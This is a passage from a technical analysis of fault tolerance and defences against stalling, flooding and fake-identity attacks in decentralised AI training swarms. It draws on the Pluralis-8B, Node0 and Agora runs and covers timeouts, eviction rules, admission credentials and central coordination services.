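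| Reducing | A reducer vanishes | All wait up to 60 seconds, then keep their own values for its slice | A cloud provider reclaims the machine |
| Returning | A peer does not receive the results | None in that round, but the peer keeps old values | A faulty download |

A slow sender can do more harm than a silent one, because a reducer can't finish a chunk until it has received data from every sender or dropped the missing ones. Each reducer expected 23 chunks per sender. A peer that sent one every ten seconds would stay within the 30-second limit between chunks but take 230 seconds to finish. Agora, the system behind the run, capped the whole round at 150 seconds, which would have ended the wait but left the round incomplete. A reducer can end the wait sooner by enforcing a minimum speed, for example by dropping any sender that falls five chunks behind the median sender.

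Newcomers can cause these delays too. In Pluralis-8B, they had zero weight in the average, which protected the result, but they still took part in every round and could delay it. Reducers could avoid this by sending newcomers the average without waiting for their chunks.

It is hard to tell a hostile peer from one with a bad connection. Contributors to Pluralis-8B often timed out, and slow uploads don't seem to have been the main cause. A peer has to send a chunk about every 6.5 seconds to finish 23 chunks in 150 seconds, and Avraham and colleagues found that the gaps between chunks were rarely longer than that. They suggest broken streams, departures, unstable connections and slow downloads instead. Even with detailed measurements, they couldn't tell which of these was responsible, so they would probably also struggle to recognise a deliberate attack.

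A peer's other work gives some evidence of whether it is stalling averaging rounds deliberately or has a bad connection. Trainers time every batch they send out, and a bad connection should slow those batches too. A peer that returns its batches promptly but keeps failing to average is worth investigating, although averaging sends data in larger bursts and may expose a bad connection that ordinary batches do not.

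### Designs that wait and designs that carry on

Conventional training software uses a synchronous barrier: no machine starts the next step until all machines have exchanged gradients. The software fixes its list of members at the start. If one disappears, the exchange hangs until it times out. The job then ends, and the operator restarts it from the last saved copy. Failures are frequent enough to matter even in a company's own cluster. Avraham and colleagues cite 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3. Pluralis-8B lost a contributor about every hour and a half during its public phase.

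If each of 16 peers has a 2% chance of failing in a given round, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28%

A single hostile peer can raise that to 100%.

Moshpit SGD, which Max Ryabinin, Eduard Gorbunov and colleagues published in 2021, limits the damage from a stalled peer by averaging in small groups. For example, nine peers can form a three-by-three grid and average first within rows, then within columns. If they hold the numbers 1 to 9 in order, the rows average 2, 5 and 8, and every column then averages 5, the overall mean. A peer that stalls in the first pass holds up only the two others in its row, though the second pass spreads the resulting error, diluted, to the other rows.

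Hivemind used this method, but Pluralis found it unsuitable. Snewin explains that it needed several exchanges for each average, which made it too slow. It also assumed 50 to 100 peers per stage, and Pluralis had far fewer, so groups often failed to form or averaged incorrectly. Each additional exchange also gives an attacker another chance to cause a delay.

**Partial results.** For Node0-7.5B, Pluralis went back to a single butterfly exchange. If a peer fails, the remaining peers finish what they can and keep their own values for its slice. According to Snewin, a peer that arrives too late to join the group takes its step without averaging. During the live run, some peers averaged with only 10% of their group.

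Pluralis chose not to retry failed rounds because they were so frequent. This also prevents an attacker from trapping the swarm in endless retries. Without retries, however, the peers' copies of the model drift apart, so Node0's peers also averaged a small part of the model's weights every five steps.

PowerSGD, the method that compressed the gradients, stores what it leaves out of one round to send later, and partial rounds corrupted this stored data. The engineers added a backup that a peer restores after a failed round. Any averaging method that carries information from one round to the next needs similar protection.

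Agora averages weights in the background, so its peers keep training while a round runs. A peer copies the weights due for averaging, sends the copy, and later adds the difference between the average and that copy to its current weights. For example, if a weight was 5.0 when the round began and the group's average is 4.6, the difference is −0.4. A peer that has trained its own value up to 5.3 during the round ends with 4.9. Replacing its value with 4.6 would have erased that progress. A peer therefore keeps its own work even when a round is delayed for a long time.

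Using only the operator's machines as reducers also limits the damage when a contributor leaves. The round loses only that peer's data, whereas losing a reducer leaves a whole slice unaveraged for everyone. Avraham and colleagues tested both failures before the run. When they shut down up to five contributors partway through sending, averaging among the remaining peers didn't noticeably suffer. When they shut down four of their own workers in one stage, that round was incomplete but the following ones were normal.

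The engineers triggered these shutdowns by writing a signal to the hash table. Anyone who copies the test should remove the shutdown mechanism from the production software, or make it accept only signals signed by the operator.

### The timeline of a bad round

Agora's settings make it possible to calculate how long an attacker could delay a round. The example round below has three failures, each starting when the previous one ends.

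| Seconds from the start | Ordinary round | Bad round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Peers declare themselves | One expected peer does not |
| 20 | The group is complete and starts sending | The others are still waiting |
| 40 | Sending continues | The window closes, and another peer joins the group but sends nothing |
| 50 | Everyone has the average | The reducers are still waiting |
| 70 | – | The reducers drop the silent sender, then one reducer fails |
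| 130 | – | The other peers give up on that reducer's slice |

The times assumed for an ordinary round are cautious, since matchmaking averaged under 20 seconds in Pluralis-8B and exchanges took under 30 seconds in tests at the minimum permitted bandwidth. The bad round takes 80 seconds longer than an ordinary one and still fits within the 150-second cap.

The cost of that delay depends on whether the peers stop computing. A step in Pluralis-8B took about 50 seconds, so 20 steps took 1,000. With the delays above, the share of total time lost would be:

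| Design | Ordinary rounds | Every round bad |
|---|---|---|
| Stops computing to average after every step | 50% | 72% |
| Stops computing to average every 20 steps | 4.8% | 11.5% |
| Averages in the background every 20 steps | 0% | 0% |

Averaging infrequently gives some protection to a run that stops for each round, because an attacker has few opportunities to delay it. According to Epoch AI, INTELLECT-1's machines computed for about 38 minutes and then stopped to synchronise for 7, so they spent about 16% of their time averaging. Delaying each round by another 80 seconds would have raised that to 18%.

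Background averaging loses no computing time, but a failed round still lets the peers' copies drift further apart. A slice that misses its turn has to wait another 400 steps, or about five and a half hours. Avraham and colleagues found that the variance between copies grew roughly in proportion to the time since the last averaging, so the variance in a slice that misses one turn should reach about twice its usual peak.

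The live run supports this design. After contributors joined, averaging in the middle stages took up to eight times as long and often timed out, but the swarm kept processing about 170,000 tokens per second. Its speed dropped temporarily twice because of a loss of computing power in one stage and a shortage of trainers.

### Choosing the timeouts

A longer timeout excludes fewer honest peers with slow connections but lets a staller waste more time. In Pluralis-8B, each contributor had to send about 1,450 megabits per round. For each timeout, the table shows the slowest connection that could send this much in time, and how much time one staller could waste in a run that stops computing every 20 steps.

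| Limit on sending | Slowest line that can finish | Time lost if one peer always stalls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 145 megabits per second | 1.0% |
| 30 seconds | 48 megabits per second | 2.9% |
| 60 seconds | 24 megabits per second | 5.7% |
| 150 seconds | 10 megabits per second | 13.0% |

Real peers need faster connections than this because the same connection also carries the data for training batches. Avraham and colleagues estimated that a contributor needed 113 megabits per second in total, or 186 if averaging used a more precise number format. In their tests with simulated contributors, fewer than 15% of exchanges failed at 200 megabits per second with delays of up to 120 milliseconds. Failure rates were higher at 50 and 100 megabits per second. An exchange counted as failed if at least one chunk was missing, but nearly all the data still arrived.

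The entry requirements were a connection speed of 200 megabits per second and a delay of at most 80 milliseconds. An operator who checks connection speeds before admitting peers can set shorter timeouts, because fewer honest peers need the extra time. An operator who wants contributors with ordinary home connections has to give every peer more time or average less data at a time.

A fixed time limit also becomes less suitable as peers join and leave. The operator could instead set the limit at, for example, twice the median time that peers took in the last ten rounds, with a hard maximum. The median is safer than the mean because a few stalling peers could easily raise the mean, while an attacker would need to control about half the group to move the median much.

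When averaging runs in the background, a long time limit wastes little computing time, which is why Agora could allow 150 seconds. But waiting longer won't help many honest peers if their connections have broken, and Pluralis' measurements suggest that this was a common cause of failure.

### How many missing peers a model can tolerate

Avraham and colleagues studied how unreliable peers affect a smaller model with about one billion parameters. They trained it with Agora in four stages of up to 16 workers, on the same averaging schedule as the larger run.

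The first experiment tested slow peers and churn, with about 87 joins and 87 departures. Around step 4,500, the researchers cut each middle stage from 16 workers to eight. From step 5,000 they added workers with progressively worse connections, until the fastest workers processed about ten times as many batches as the slowest. The loss still generally followed that of a run with equal workers and no churn.

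Around step 6,500, the researchers added harsher conditions, with delays of 80 milliseconds. Some averaging rounds then took as long as 277 seconds, and seven of the 36 workers under stress removed themselves after repeated failures. The loss kept falling, but more slowly, then returned to its earlier pace as the failing workers left and rounds became shorter.

The second experiment gave all workers equal amounts of work and made averaging fail on purpose. Contributors joined in phases:

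| Phase | What the joining contributors did |
|---|---|
| Control | Completed every round |
| Light | Hung while sending in one round in five |
| Heavy | Hung in every second round |
| Disconnect | Crashed once, after about 100 rounds |
| Post-join | Joined cleanly, then hung in every second round |
| Zombie | Hung in every round and never left |
| Aggressive | Hung in every round and left after two failures |

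In each middle stage, eight of the 12 permanent workers also had faults. They hung or crashed, some while sending their data and some while returning averages as reducers.

Between about steps 9,000 and 12,000, the loss nearly stopped falling, at around 3.1. During the same period, participation, the share of expected peers that completed a round, stayed below roughly 85%. The loss began to fall faster as the failing workers left. The last had gone by about step 14,000, and the loss then fell from 3.04 to 2.97 by the end of the run.

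The 85% figure comes from one run of one small model, and several kinds of failure changed at once during that run. The failures also followed a schedule, whereas an attacker could choose the worst moments. The figure is therefore better treated as an alarm level than as a proven safe limit. The recovery is more reassuring because it suggests that stalling delays training without permanently damaging the model.

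In a group of 16 peers, at least 14 must complete a round to keep participation above 85%. If three fail every time, participation falls to 81%. An attacker would have needed seven of the 12 contributor places in a Pluralis-8B stage to hold a majority, so slowing the model's progress takes fewer than half as many identities as outvoting the other contributors.

The live run stayed well above this level most of the time. In one middle stage, the reducers received 99–100% of the expected data on average. Averaging got worse around steps 10,000, 40,000 and 50,000, and the peers' copies drifted further apart, but the next successful round for each slice corrected the drift. Avraham and colleagues found that the extra drift had no measurable effect on the loss, though they could compare only the copies on Pluralis' own machines.

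A peer that leaves can also disturb training between rounds. Each batch's backward pass should use the same peers as its forward pass, because their copies of the weights differ slightly. If one has left, the trainer has to use another peer, which computes a somewhat wrong gradient. In an experiment that chose the backward route at random for every batch, the loss after 8,000 steps was about 0.4 higher than with fixed routes. Occasional departures affect far fewer batches, so they should do much less harm.

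### Evicting peers that keep failing

The ablations led Pluralis to make each Pluralis-8B worker shut itself down if it failed two of its last three averaging rounds. Node0-7.5B had evicted peers only after two failures in a row, so a peer that failed every second round could have stayed indefinitely.

The stricter rule also removes honest peers sooner. The table shows their average time before eviction, assuming one round every 1,000 seconds and independent random failures.

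| How the peer fails | Two failures in a row | Two failures in three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| At random, 1% of rounds | 117 days | 59 days |
| At random, 5% of rounds | 4.9 days | 2.6 days |
| At random, 15% of rounds | 14 hours | 8.5 hours |
| Every second round | Never | After its second failure |
| Every third round | Never | Never |

An honest peer that fails 15% of its rounds would last 8.5 hours on average, and it would spend the first seven catching up at weight zero. A swarm with many such peers would keep losing them just as they become useful. An operator who counted every missing chunk as a failure would evict almost every peer, since peers in Pluralis-8B often missed the result from one of the four reducers.

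A patient attacker could exploit the pattern in the last row. If eight of 16 peers each missed every third round, they would hold average participation to 83% without breaking the rule. A second limit over a longer period, such as 15 failures in the last 50 rounds, would catch them, because each would have 16 or 17. An honest peer with a random failure rate of 15% would reach that limit in only about 0.5% of 50-round periods.

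Self-termination works only if the peer runs the original software. It suits Pluralis because it needs no central service to monitor faults and no access to contributors' machines, which the company doesn't have. But an attacker can delete the check and become a zombie like those in the experiment. The reducers detect which peers failed, so they should keep their own count of failures and report repeat offenders to whatever service renews the peers' credentials.

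An attacker can also use eviction against honest peers. Interrupting a peer's connection for just two rounds can make the peer shut down, after which it has to queue for admission again and spend about seven hours catching up. A gentler rule would first set a failing peer's weight to zero and stop waiting for its data, then evict it only if the failures continue.

Pluralis-8B's workers also shut down immediately if they couldn't fetch the swarm's progress or lost their connections to other peers. An attacker who captured the progress record in the hash table might therefore have been able to remove a whole stage. A peer should try to fetch the operator's copy of the record before shutting down. If a quarter of a group fails in the same round, the likely cause is a network fault, a reducer or an attack, so that round shouldn't count against any peer.

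### Removal without proof

A swarm without trusted reducers needs another way to evict peers, and Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol, Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce (BTARD), provides two. If a peer submits a false gradient, others can recompute it and prove the fault. If a peer withholds data from one particular peer, only the intended recipient can detect this, and it has no proof. BTARD therefore lets any peer remove any other without evidence, but the peer that does so must leave too.

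Suppose a share δ of n peers is hostile. When a hostile peer removes an honest one, both leave, and the new hostile share is

(δn − 1) / (n − 2)

This is smaller than δ if δn − 1 < δn − 2δ, which simplifies to 2δ < 1. So when hostile peers are a minority, using the rule against honest peers reduces their share of the network. The following example starts with seven hostile peers out of 16.

| Honest peers removed | Hostile peers left | Honest peers left | Hostile share |
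|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | 43.8% |
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 42.9% |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 40.0% |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 25.0% |
| 7 | 0 | 2 | 0% |

An attacker could try to remove two honest peers at once by sending two removal messages. BTARD prevents this by having all peers collect the messages until the end of the step and process them in the same order. Once a peer is removed, the others ignore any further messages that involve it.

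The arithmetic protects the honest majority, but it doesn't keep the run going. In the example, the attacker loses every vote but still reduces a swarm of 16 to two peers, which is a success for someone who only wants to stop the training. The rule also depends on removed attackers staying out. If a new identity takes no effort to create, the attacker can keep returning and remove one honest peer each time.

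Ordinary connection failures can also lead honest peers to remove each other. Gorbunov and colleagues reason that every mutual removal takes out at least one hostile peer, but this is true only if honest peers never fail to deliver their data, and on the internet they often do. If an honest peer removes another honest peer after a timeout, the seven attackers make up half of the 14 remaining peers, and the protocol's assumption of an honest majority no longer holds. A peer should therefore retry through a different route, perhaps by asking a third peer to pass on the data, and use mutual removal only after several failures.

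A peer can also hold up other parts of BTARD. The peers choose whom to check by combining random numbers, and a peer that refuses to reveal its number forces them to start again. The others ban that peer before restarting, so the attacker loses an identity with each delay. The protocol runs most of its checks in the background, leaving two points per step at which peers have to wait for each other.

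### Overloading peers with ordinary requests

An attacker can also exhaust a swarm with requests that look normal one at a time. One such attack in federated learning is denial of service by fake identities, which an earlier study called "training inflation", according to *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024). If 30% of the registered identities are fakes that never reply and the central server picks ten participants per round, at least one will be silent in 97% of rounds. The server then has to wait for its timeout, and it receives seven updates per round on average. Li and colleagues also describe a study in which attackers cut bandwidth and delayed replies, and the model learned significantly more slowly and less well.

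Repeated joining can strain a Kademlia table because each new node makes other nodes update their routing tables and may change which nodes store a record. Even honest newcomers can slow the table down. When Pluralis-8B opened to the public, the number of peers doubled, but the hash table handled about 20% fewer reads and 60% fewer writes per minute, and each operation took nine to ten times as long. Avraham and colleagues attribute this to slow contributors that stored records and forwarded lookups. The delays eased later in the run.

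Agora limited how many peers could join in a given period and let none join within two steps of an averaging round. An operator can also make accounts that have just left wait before rejoining. This would also limit a smaller problem, which is that a newcomer processes real batches for 100 steps without counting them towards its stage's progress. Over the whole run, these uncounted batches put the middle stages up to 540 steps behind the others, or 0.9% of the total, with a negligible effect on training.

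Newcomers to Node0-7.5B downloaded their starting state from working peers. Sending one layer takes more than three minutes at 100 megabits per second, and many contributors had slower connections. A newcomer that hadn't finished within five rounds had to restart the download, so a slow but honest peer could put as much load on its neighbours as an attacker. Moving the files to cloud storage, as Pluralis did for its next run, takes this load off the peers but leaves the operator to pay for the traffic. Expiring download links and a daily limit per account would keep the bill down.

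Agora avoids the slowdown that occurred in Node0-7.5B when trainers sent work to new peers first. Agora's trainers track how many seconds of work they have given each peer and choose the one with the lowest total. If three peers stand at 100, 102 and 105 seconds, a newcomer that started at zero and needed ten seconds per batch would get the next ten batches in a row. Agora starts it at 105 instead, so it waits its turn, and a peer gains no advantage by leaving and rejoining.

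Agora's workers need public addresses so that trainers and other peers can reach them, but anyone who learns an address can flood it with junk traffic. Agora's peers reject connections without a valid credential, which protects their memory and processors, but the junk still uses up their bandwidth. A home contributor with 200 megabits per second can do little about that, and only the internet provider can filter the traffic before it reaches them.

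The reducers need the most protection, because every contributor in a stage must know their addresses, and a flood that disables one of four reducers leaves a quarter of each round unaveraged. The operator should put them with hosting companies that filter floods, spread them over at least two providers, and keep spare machines at unpublished addresses that can take over in the next round. A flood on an ordinary contributor matters less, as long as the software treats the missed rounds as a temporary fault and doesn't evict the contributor.

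## Using a central service to admit and coordinate peers

An operator who runs the reducers, the bootstrap nodes and a backup copy of every coordination record already provides much of what a swarm needs, and the remaining step is to run all admission and coordination. Peers then register with one service, get each other's addresses from it and use it to form averaging groups, but still send the heavy traffic directly to each other.

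A central service removes most attacks on discovery. An attacker can't capture a key by placing nodes near it, because the operator's database holds every record. All peers read the same list, so they form the same groups, and a newcomer no longer depends on unknown peers for its view of the swarm. But the run now depends on one organisation. If its servers fail, or a flood of traffic, a court or a hosting company takes them offline, the volunteers have nothing to replace them with. The operator can also hide a peer's records from the others, who would have trouble noticing.

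In its overview of Agora, Pluralis says it wants independence so that training can continue at a reduced speed if a government revokes the contracts for cloud graphics cards at short notice. A hash table spread over contributors' machines might survive that. It is less clear that a service on the company's own infrastructure would, yet over three runs Pluralis has moved its coordination towards such a service.

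### From one hash table to a Metadata Store

In Node0-7.5B, the peers of every stage at first registered in a single hash table. According to Snewin, this table quickly became a bottleneck as the number of stages and participants grew, so the engineers gave each stage its own table. Pluralis-8B kept that arrangement, with seven tables for the stages and an eighth that the trainers shared.

The split reduced the load, but slow contributors still delayed everyone's lookups. The 745 trainers active in Pluralis-8B added to the delay, since a hash table slows down disproportionately as it gains nodes. Peers also disagreed about who was present, and some reported averaging groups that were larger than expected. Avraham and colleagues describe the drawbacks of coordinating through a hash table as trade-offs they accepted for decentralisation.

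In September 2026, Pluralis-13B replaced the hash tables with the Metadata Store. A worker signs a record of its stage, address or progress and sends it over an encrypted web connection. The store's interface authenticates callers, verifies the signature and limits request rates. The database behind it is on a private network, so outsiders can reach only the interface.

| | Node0-7.5B | Pluralis-8B | Pluralis-13B |
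|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, progress and matchmaking | One hash table, later one per stage | One hash table per stage, one for trainers | Metadata Store |
| Moving batches between stages | Through trainers | Through trainers | Directly between workers |
| Admission | Authorizer | Authorizer | Central authorization service |

Pluralis calls the run a systems test of an upgraded architecture. It does not say why it adopted the store, and it does not attribute the change to attacks. The most likely reason is the slowdown in Pluralis-8B.

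The load is modest for a central server. The hash tables in Pluralis-8B handled on the order of 100,000 operations a minute, or about 1,700 a second, which an ordinary in-memory database can manage. According to Pluralis, workers in the new design refresh their list of the next stage's workers about every 30 seconds. With 200 workers, the store would receive about seven such requests a second.

The second change in the table, unlike the first, takes a central component out of the data path. Trainers used to carry every batch from stage to stage, but now each worker picks a worker in the next stage and sends its output there. This also removes the trainers' timings, which were the best independent check on how much work a peer had done. In Pluralis-13B, the worker in the previous stage measures that instead, and it may belong to another contributor or to the same one as the peer it measures.

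Signatures limit the damage if someone breaks into the store. As long as readers also check them, an intruder can hide records or return old ones but can't invent a peer's progress. Signatures don't stop a peer from signing a false sample count, so the limits on sums and maximums are still necessary.

### The credential that peers show each other

Choosing who may join is pointless if peers then accept connections from anyone who has their address. To prevent this, Agora's Authorizer gives each admitted node a signed credential containing its identity, its public key and an expiry time. Every participant has the Authorizer's public key in advance.

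When two nodes connect, they exchange credentials. Each node verifies the Authorizer's signature on the other's credential, then checks that the other can sign the opening messages with the private key that matches the credential's public key. Someone who has copied another node's credential fails the second check because the copy doesn't include the private key. The messages also contain fresh values, so replaying a recorded exchange fails too. Neither node has to contact the Authorizer, so ordinary traffic doesn't pass through it.

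The operator removes a peer by refusing to renew its credential. The peer loses access when its current credential expires, provided the other peers check expiry on open connections as well as new ones. Otherwise, a banned peer could stay for as long as it kept its connections open.

A separate program, the Health Monitor, compares the peers announced in the hash table with the admission records. It alerts the operator if a node is unauthorized or serves the wrong stage. The monitor reads the same hash table as the peers, so an attacker who hides records there can also hide them from the monitor.

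### Allowlists and accounts

The strictest way to admit people is an allowlist of participants whom someone has approved by name. The 2021 volunteer run that Diskin and colleagues describe combined an allowlist with accounts on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. This is practical for 40 volunteers, but clients at 612 internet addresses tried to join Pluralis-8B, and vetting them at ten minutes each would have taken 102 hours. Honest volunteers give up some privacy and have to wait, and people with no connection to the project may never get in. An attacker has to make up a believable person for every account, so creating fifty accounts is slow.

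Pluralis still required a Hugging Face account but let anyone with one apply. Spheron, a hosting provider, tells contributors in its Node0 setup guide to provide a Hugging Face token with read permission. For Agora, Pluralis uses the token only to identify the contributor, so the token needs no permissions. Volunteers therefore no longer have to trust the training software with access to their private files.

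An attacker can open an account for free with only an email address. Pluralis' *Requirements* limits each account to two peers, while the company's *Advanced* guide gives a limit of five. To hold 30 of the 60 contributor places in Pluralis-8B, one person would therefore have needed 15 accounts under the lower limit or six under the higher one. Pluralis also ties each node's key to one account, so a banned user can't reuse the key with a second account but can easily create a new one.

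Avraham and colleagues report 330 contributor nodes, 208 internet addresses that gained admission at least once, and 176 node operators for the run. These counts can differ because a person can own several machines, a machine with four graphics cards runs four peers, and a household or university may share one address. The 176 operators are probably accounts, since Pluralis does not personally know many of them, and the number of people behind them is unknown.

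An operator can make accounts scarcer by accepting only those that existed before it announced the run. Attackers can't create such accounts later, but they can buy them. The rule also shuts out honest people who sign up after hearing about the project. A compromise is to let new accounts run one peer and older ones run several.

Accounts are more useful for enforcing bans than for counting participants. A banned attacker needs a new account, a free place and about seven hours of catching up before its weights are included in the average. That is a real loss of time for someone with one graphics card, but it matters less to someone who already has spare accounts waiting.

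### The software check

The Authorizer also checks that a joining node runs an unmodified copy of the client. Avraham and colleagues present this as protection against participants who might corrupt gradients or poison the model. Snewin describes the code check in Node0 as "a weak form of verification", which seems more accurate.

The weakness is that the contributor controls the machine the client runs on. A modified program can usually be made to give the server the same answer as the genuine one. A contributor can also join with the genuine program and change it later. Bypassing the check takes skill, but an attacker can reuse the same workaround for every identity.

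The check also doesn't show that copies are running on separate machines. Ten genuine copies in ten containers on one computer all pass, and they should, because an honest owner of several graphics cards joins the same way.

The software check does catch outdated clients, which might otherwise write records that newer ones can't read. But it can exclude volunteers with unusual hardware, who may have to patch the software to make it run. Every mandatory update also forces the whole swarm to restart, so the operator should update one stage at a time and accept the previous version for a day or two.

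### Bandwidth, latency and reachability

Pluralis-8B required contributors to have at least 200 megabits per second of bandwidth, a delay of no more than 80 milliseconds, and a port open to incoming connections. These limits make sense from an engineering standpoint. Contributors with the shortest delays processed about 98 batches a minute and those with the longest about 58, although the two groups also had different graphics cards. Bandwidth above the minimum made no difference.

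The rules are hard for volunteers to meet. Pluralis' peers were in North America, and *Requirements* warns that machines in Europe, Asia and South America almost always fail the latency test. Home users also have to configure their routers to accept incoming connections.

An attacker can meet all three requirements by renting machines in an American data centre. In Pluralis-8B, the L40S, a data-centre card, made up 22% of contributor nodes overall, 51% of those with delays under 20 milliseconds, and none of those with delays between 60 and 80 milliseconds. A strict latency limit favours machines that are easiest to rent in bulk, so although it is sensible for performance, it isn't a reliable defence against Sybils.

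According to Pluralis' *Running Agora*, the client runs an internet speed test before it joins. A modified client could report any speed, so it is safer for the operator to take the measurement, for example by timing the newcomer's download of its starting weights. Like Douceur's resource tests, this test exposes identities that share an internet connection only if the operator tests them all at once.

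Latency is harder to fake, because a machine can delay its reply but can't send it before the question arrives. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply within 80 milliseconds proves that the machine answering is within 8,000 kilometres. That machine could still be a small rented server, with the graphics card elsewhere.

The client announces the address at which others can reach it, and the Authorizer may test that address by trying to connect to it. If the Authorizer tries any address it receives, people can use it to send unwanted connection requests to third parties. Limiting each account to a few attempts, with a pause between them, prevents this.

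### Who gets the next free place

While the run has room, the Authorizer admits newcomers gradually from a queue so that they don't overload the swarm, and a newcomer can download its weights while it waits. Once Pluralis-8B was full, the Authorizer rejected requests instead of queuing them, so each place that opened up went to the next peer to ask.

This favors clients that ask more often. On a typical day, tens of clients sent about 100,000 requests in total. If there were 50 clients, each asked about every 43 seconds. Another client asking every second would have sent 46% of all requests, and so would have had about a 46% chance of getting the next place. In a draw with one ticket per account, its chance would have been 1 in 51, or 2%. The honest clients waited a median of 5.8 hours, and some waited as long as 11 days.

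A waiting list with one entry per account would be fairer and would remove most of the traffic. The attacker could still enter many accounts, but would gain nothing by asking more often. The operator could draw from the list at random and limit how many places go to one address block or hosting provider per day. That limit would make honest contributors who rent from a popular provider wait longer.

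A run is most vulnerable when it opens, because every place is free. Pluralis-8B filled its 60 places within two days, and on 20 May it had 107 joins. An attacker with accounts ready could have taken a large part of the swarm then. Opening ten places a day would have spread admissions over six days and given the operator time to check who was joining.

Requests that arrived at almost the same moment sometimes passed the cap check together, so the fleet reached 63 peers, three over the cap. The extra peers did no harm, but the same fault in a limit of two peers per account would matter more. The service should reserve a place and count it in a single database operation.

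The Authorizer also assigns each newcomer to a stage, so an attacker can't choose to join the weakest one. It sends newcomers to the stage with the least capacity, and the five middle stages each held about a fifth of the contributors throughout. An attacker can exploit this predictable rule by knocking several honest peers out of one stage. The Authorizer will then fill the gap with the next arrivals, some of which may be the attacker's. Choosing at random among all the stages with a free place would make this attack less reliable.

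Another drawback of balanced placement is that an account with five peers could end up with one in each of the five middle stages, and so obtain every part of the model that contributors are allowed to hold. Keeping an account's peers in one stage would prevent that but bring the account closer to a majority there. The operator has to decide whether it is more worried about theft or sabotage. If the weights will be public anyway, it should spread the peers out.

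### Hardware attestation

Some processors support remote attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and the chip uses it to sign a statement about the hardware and the software that has started on it. A server then checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. This addresses the main weakness of Agora's software check, because the contributor doesn't control the key. Avraham and colleagues don't describe any hardware attestation in Agora.

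Attestation is most useful to a swarm because every chip has a different key. If the Authorizer records which chips it has admitted and refuses duplicates, one graphics card can't pass as ten. Of the checks described here, only attestation can count devices. It can't detect that several devices belong to the same owner, so an attacker who rents 30 suitable cards will pass 30 times.

Requiring attestation would exclude many volunteers, leaving a swarm that consists mostly of rented servers. NVIDIA introduced this kind of protection for graphics processors with its H100 data-centre card and doesn't offer it on its consumer GeForce cards. Two GeForce models, the RTX 4090 and 5090, made up 55% of Pluralis-8B's contributor nodes. The training client also runs partly on the main processor, which needs attestation too, and desktop processors generally lack the necessary features.

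The chip's secret is also not completely safe from the chip's owner. In October 2025, researchers presented an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors using equipment that cost under $1,000. Because the attack requires physical access to the machine, a cloud company's customers have some protection from it, but in an open swarm the suspected attacker may own the machine.

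Attestation is therefore best kept optional. A peer that offers it could qualify for a sensitive role, such as reducing, while ordinary contributors join without it. The operator should also plan for times when the manufacturer's verification service is unreachable, so that the service doesn't become another point of failure.

### A coordinator on a blockchain

A blockchain is an intermediate option between a company's server and a hash table. Psyche, the training network from Nous Research, runs its coordinator as a program on Solana. The program records the participants and the run's current phase, and it supplies a random number that participants use to determine who processes which data. Solana's validators, which are hundreds of independently run machines, execute the program and store the result.

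The training data stays off the chain. Nous Research cut each update to less than a third of its original size by sending only the signs of certain values, but the updates are still far too large to store on hundreds of machines. Participants exchange them directly, so an attacker who floods or isolates a participant can still keep it from contributing, regardless of the coordinator's state.

This coordinator doesn't depend on Nous Research keeping a server online, and an attacker can't stop it by flooding one address. Everyone can see the same history of who joined and when. Each change requires a transaction with a small fee, which discourages spam slightly but means participants need a funded account.

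However, the run is also vulnerable to the chain's failures. In September 2021, bots targeting a token sale flooded Solana with transactions, stopping the network and every program on it for about 17 hours. Solana has changed a good deal since then, but an attack on another program can still disrupt a training run on a shared chain.

Peers also need a way to read the chain, and most software does this through a company's server. If all the peers use the same provider, flooding that provider cuts them off from the coordinator even though the coordinator is still working. Each peer should use at least two providers and compare their responses.

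Someone still has to decide who may join a run coordinated through a blockchain. Psyche's Consilience run accepted only approved participants. An on-chain program that accepted every funded account would face the same Sybil problem as a distributed hash table that anyone can join.

### When the gatekeeper is the target

The address of a public admission service can't be secret. Agora's client comes with a file that lists the authorization server and the bootstrap nodes, so anyone who downloads the client knows where to send a flood of traffic. The consequences depend on which service goes down. The table below lists them, based on the design rather than a test.

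| Service lost | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Authorizer | Admissions, renewals and bans | Training, until credentials expire |
| Storage for starting weights | Newcomers can't start | Training among existing peers |
| Metadata Store | New averaging groups, shared progress counts, discovery of newcomers | Batches between workers that already have each other's addresses |
| Monitoring | The operator's view of the run | Training |

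Evidence for the last row comes from Pluralis-8B, where training continued while the Health Monitor was offline from 18 May until contributors joined.

Apart from the credentials, losing the Authorizer is less urgent than it looks. About 17 contributors left Pluralis-8B each day, out of about 61 present. If they had kept leaving at the same proportional rate and nobody had replaced them, about 46 would have remained after one day and 26 after three. With Pluralis' own machines, that would have been enough to continue training at a lower speed.

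Short-lived credentials can make the same outage much worse. If they last an hour and peers renew them every half hour, the first honest peers lose their credentials 30 minutes into an outage, and nobody has a valid one after an hour. An attacker who can keep the Authorizer offline for an hour can therefore stop the entire run without attacking any peers. With credentials that last 12 hours and renew after six, the swarm loses no peers during a six-hour outage, but a banned peer may stay for up to 12 hours.

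An operator can avoid most of this conflict by issuing long-lived credentials and publishing a separate signed list of banned identities. Peers fetch the list every few minutes and keep using the last copy if they can't get a new one. During an outage, honest peers keep their access and only new bans are delayed.

The Metadata Store is harder to do without. If it fails, workers can still pass batches to each other, but they can't form averaging groups or tell when the stage's total has reached the target, which is when they take their optimizer step. In Pluralis-8B, a worker that couldn't fetch the swarm's progress shut itself down. If a swarm with a central store kept that rule, a short outage would empty the swarm, and every peer would need readmission at once.

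If the store is unavailable, workers could instead keep to their recent schedule. For example, if a stage has been taking a step every 50 seconds, each worker can continue at that rate with the samples it has. Without averaging, the workers' copies of the weights drift apart, so this should have a limit. Pluralis-13B averages 5% of its weights every five steps, so each weight is averaged once every 100 steps. A reasonable rule would be to continue for 100 steps, then pause with the weights in memory until the store returns.

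### Replicas, cached lists and rate limits

**Replication** protects well against ordinary failures. A server that is down 1% of the time would be unavailable for 9.6 hours of a 40-day run. Two servers that fail independently would be down at the same time for about six minutes. But the servers must agree. If each accepts records separately, peers may read different lists and form different groups, which was one of the hash table's faults. The usual solution is three servers that accept a change only when two of them agree. At the same failure rate, at least two of the three would be down for about 17 minutes of the run.

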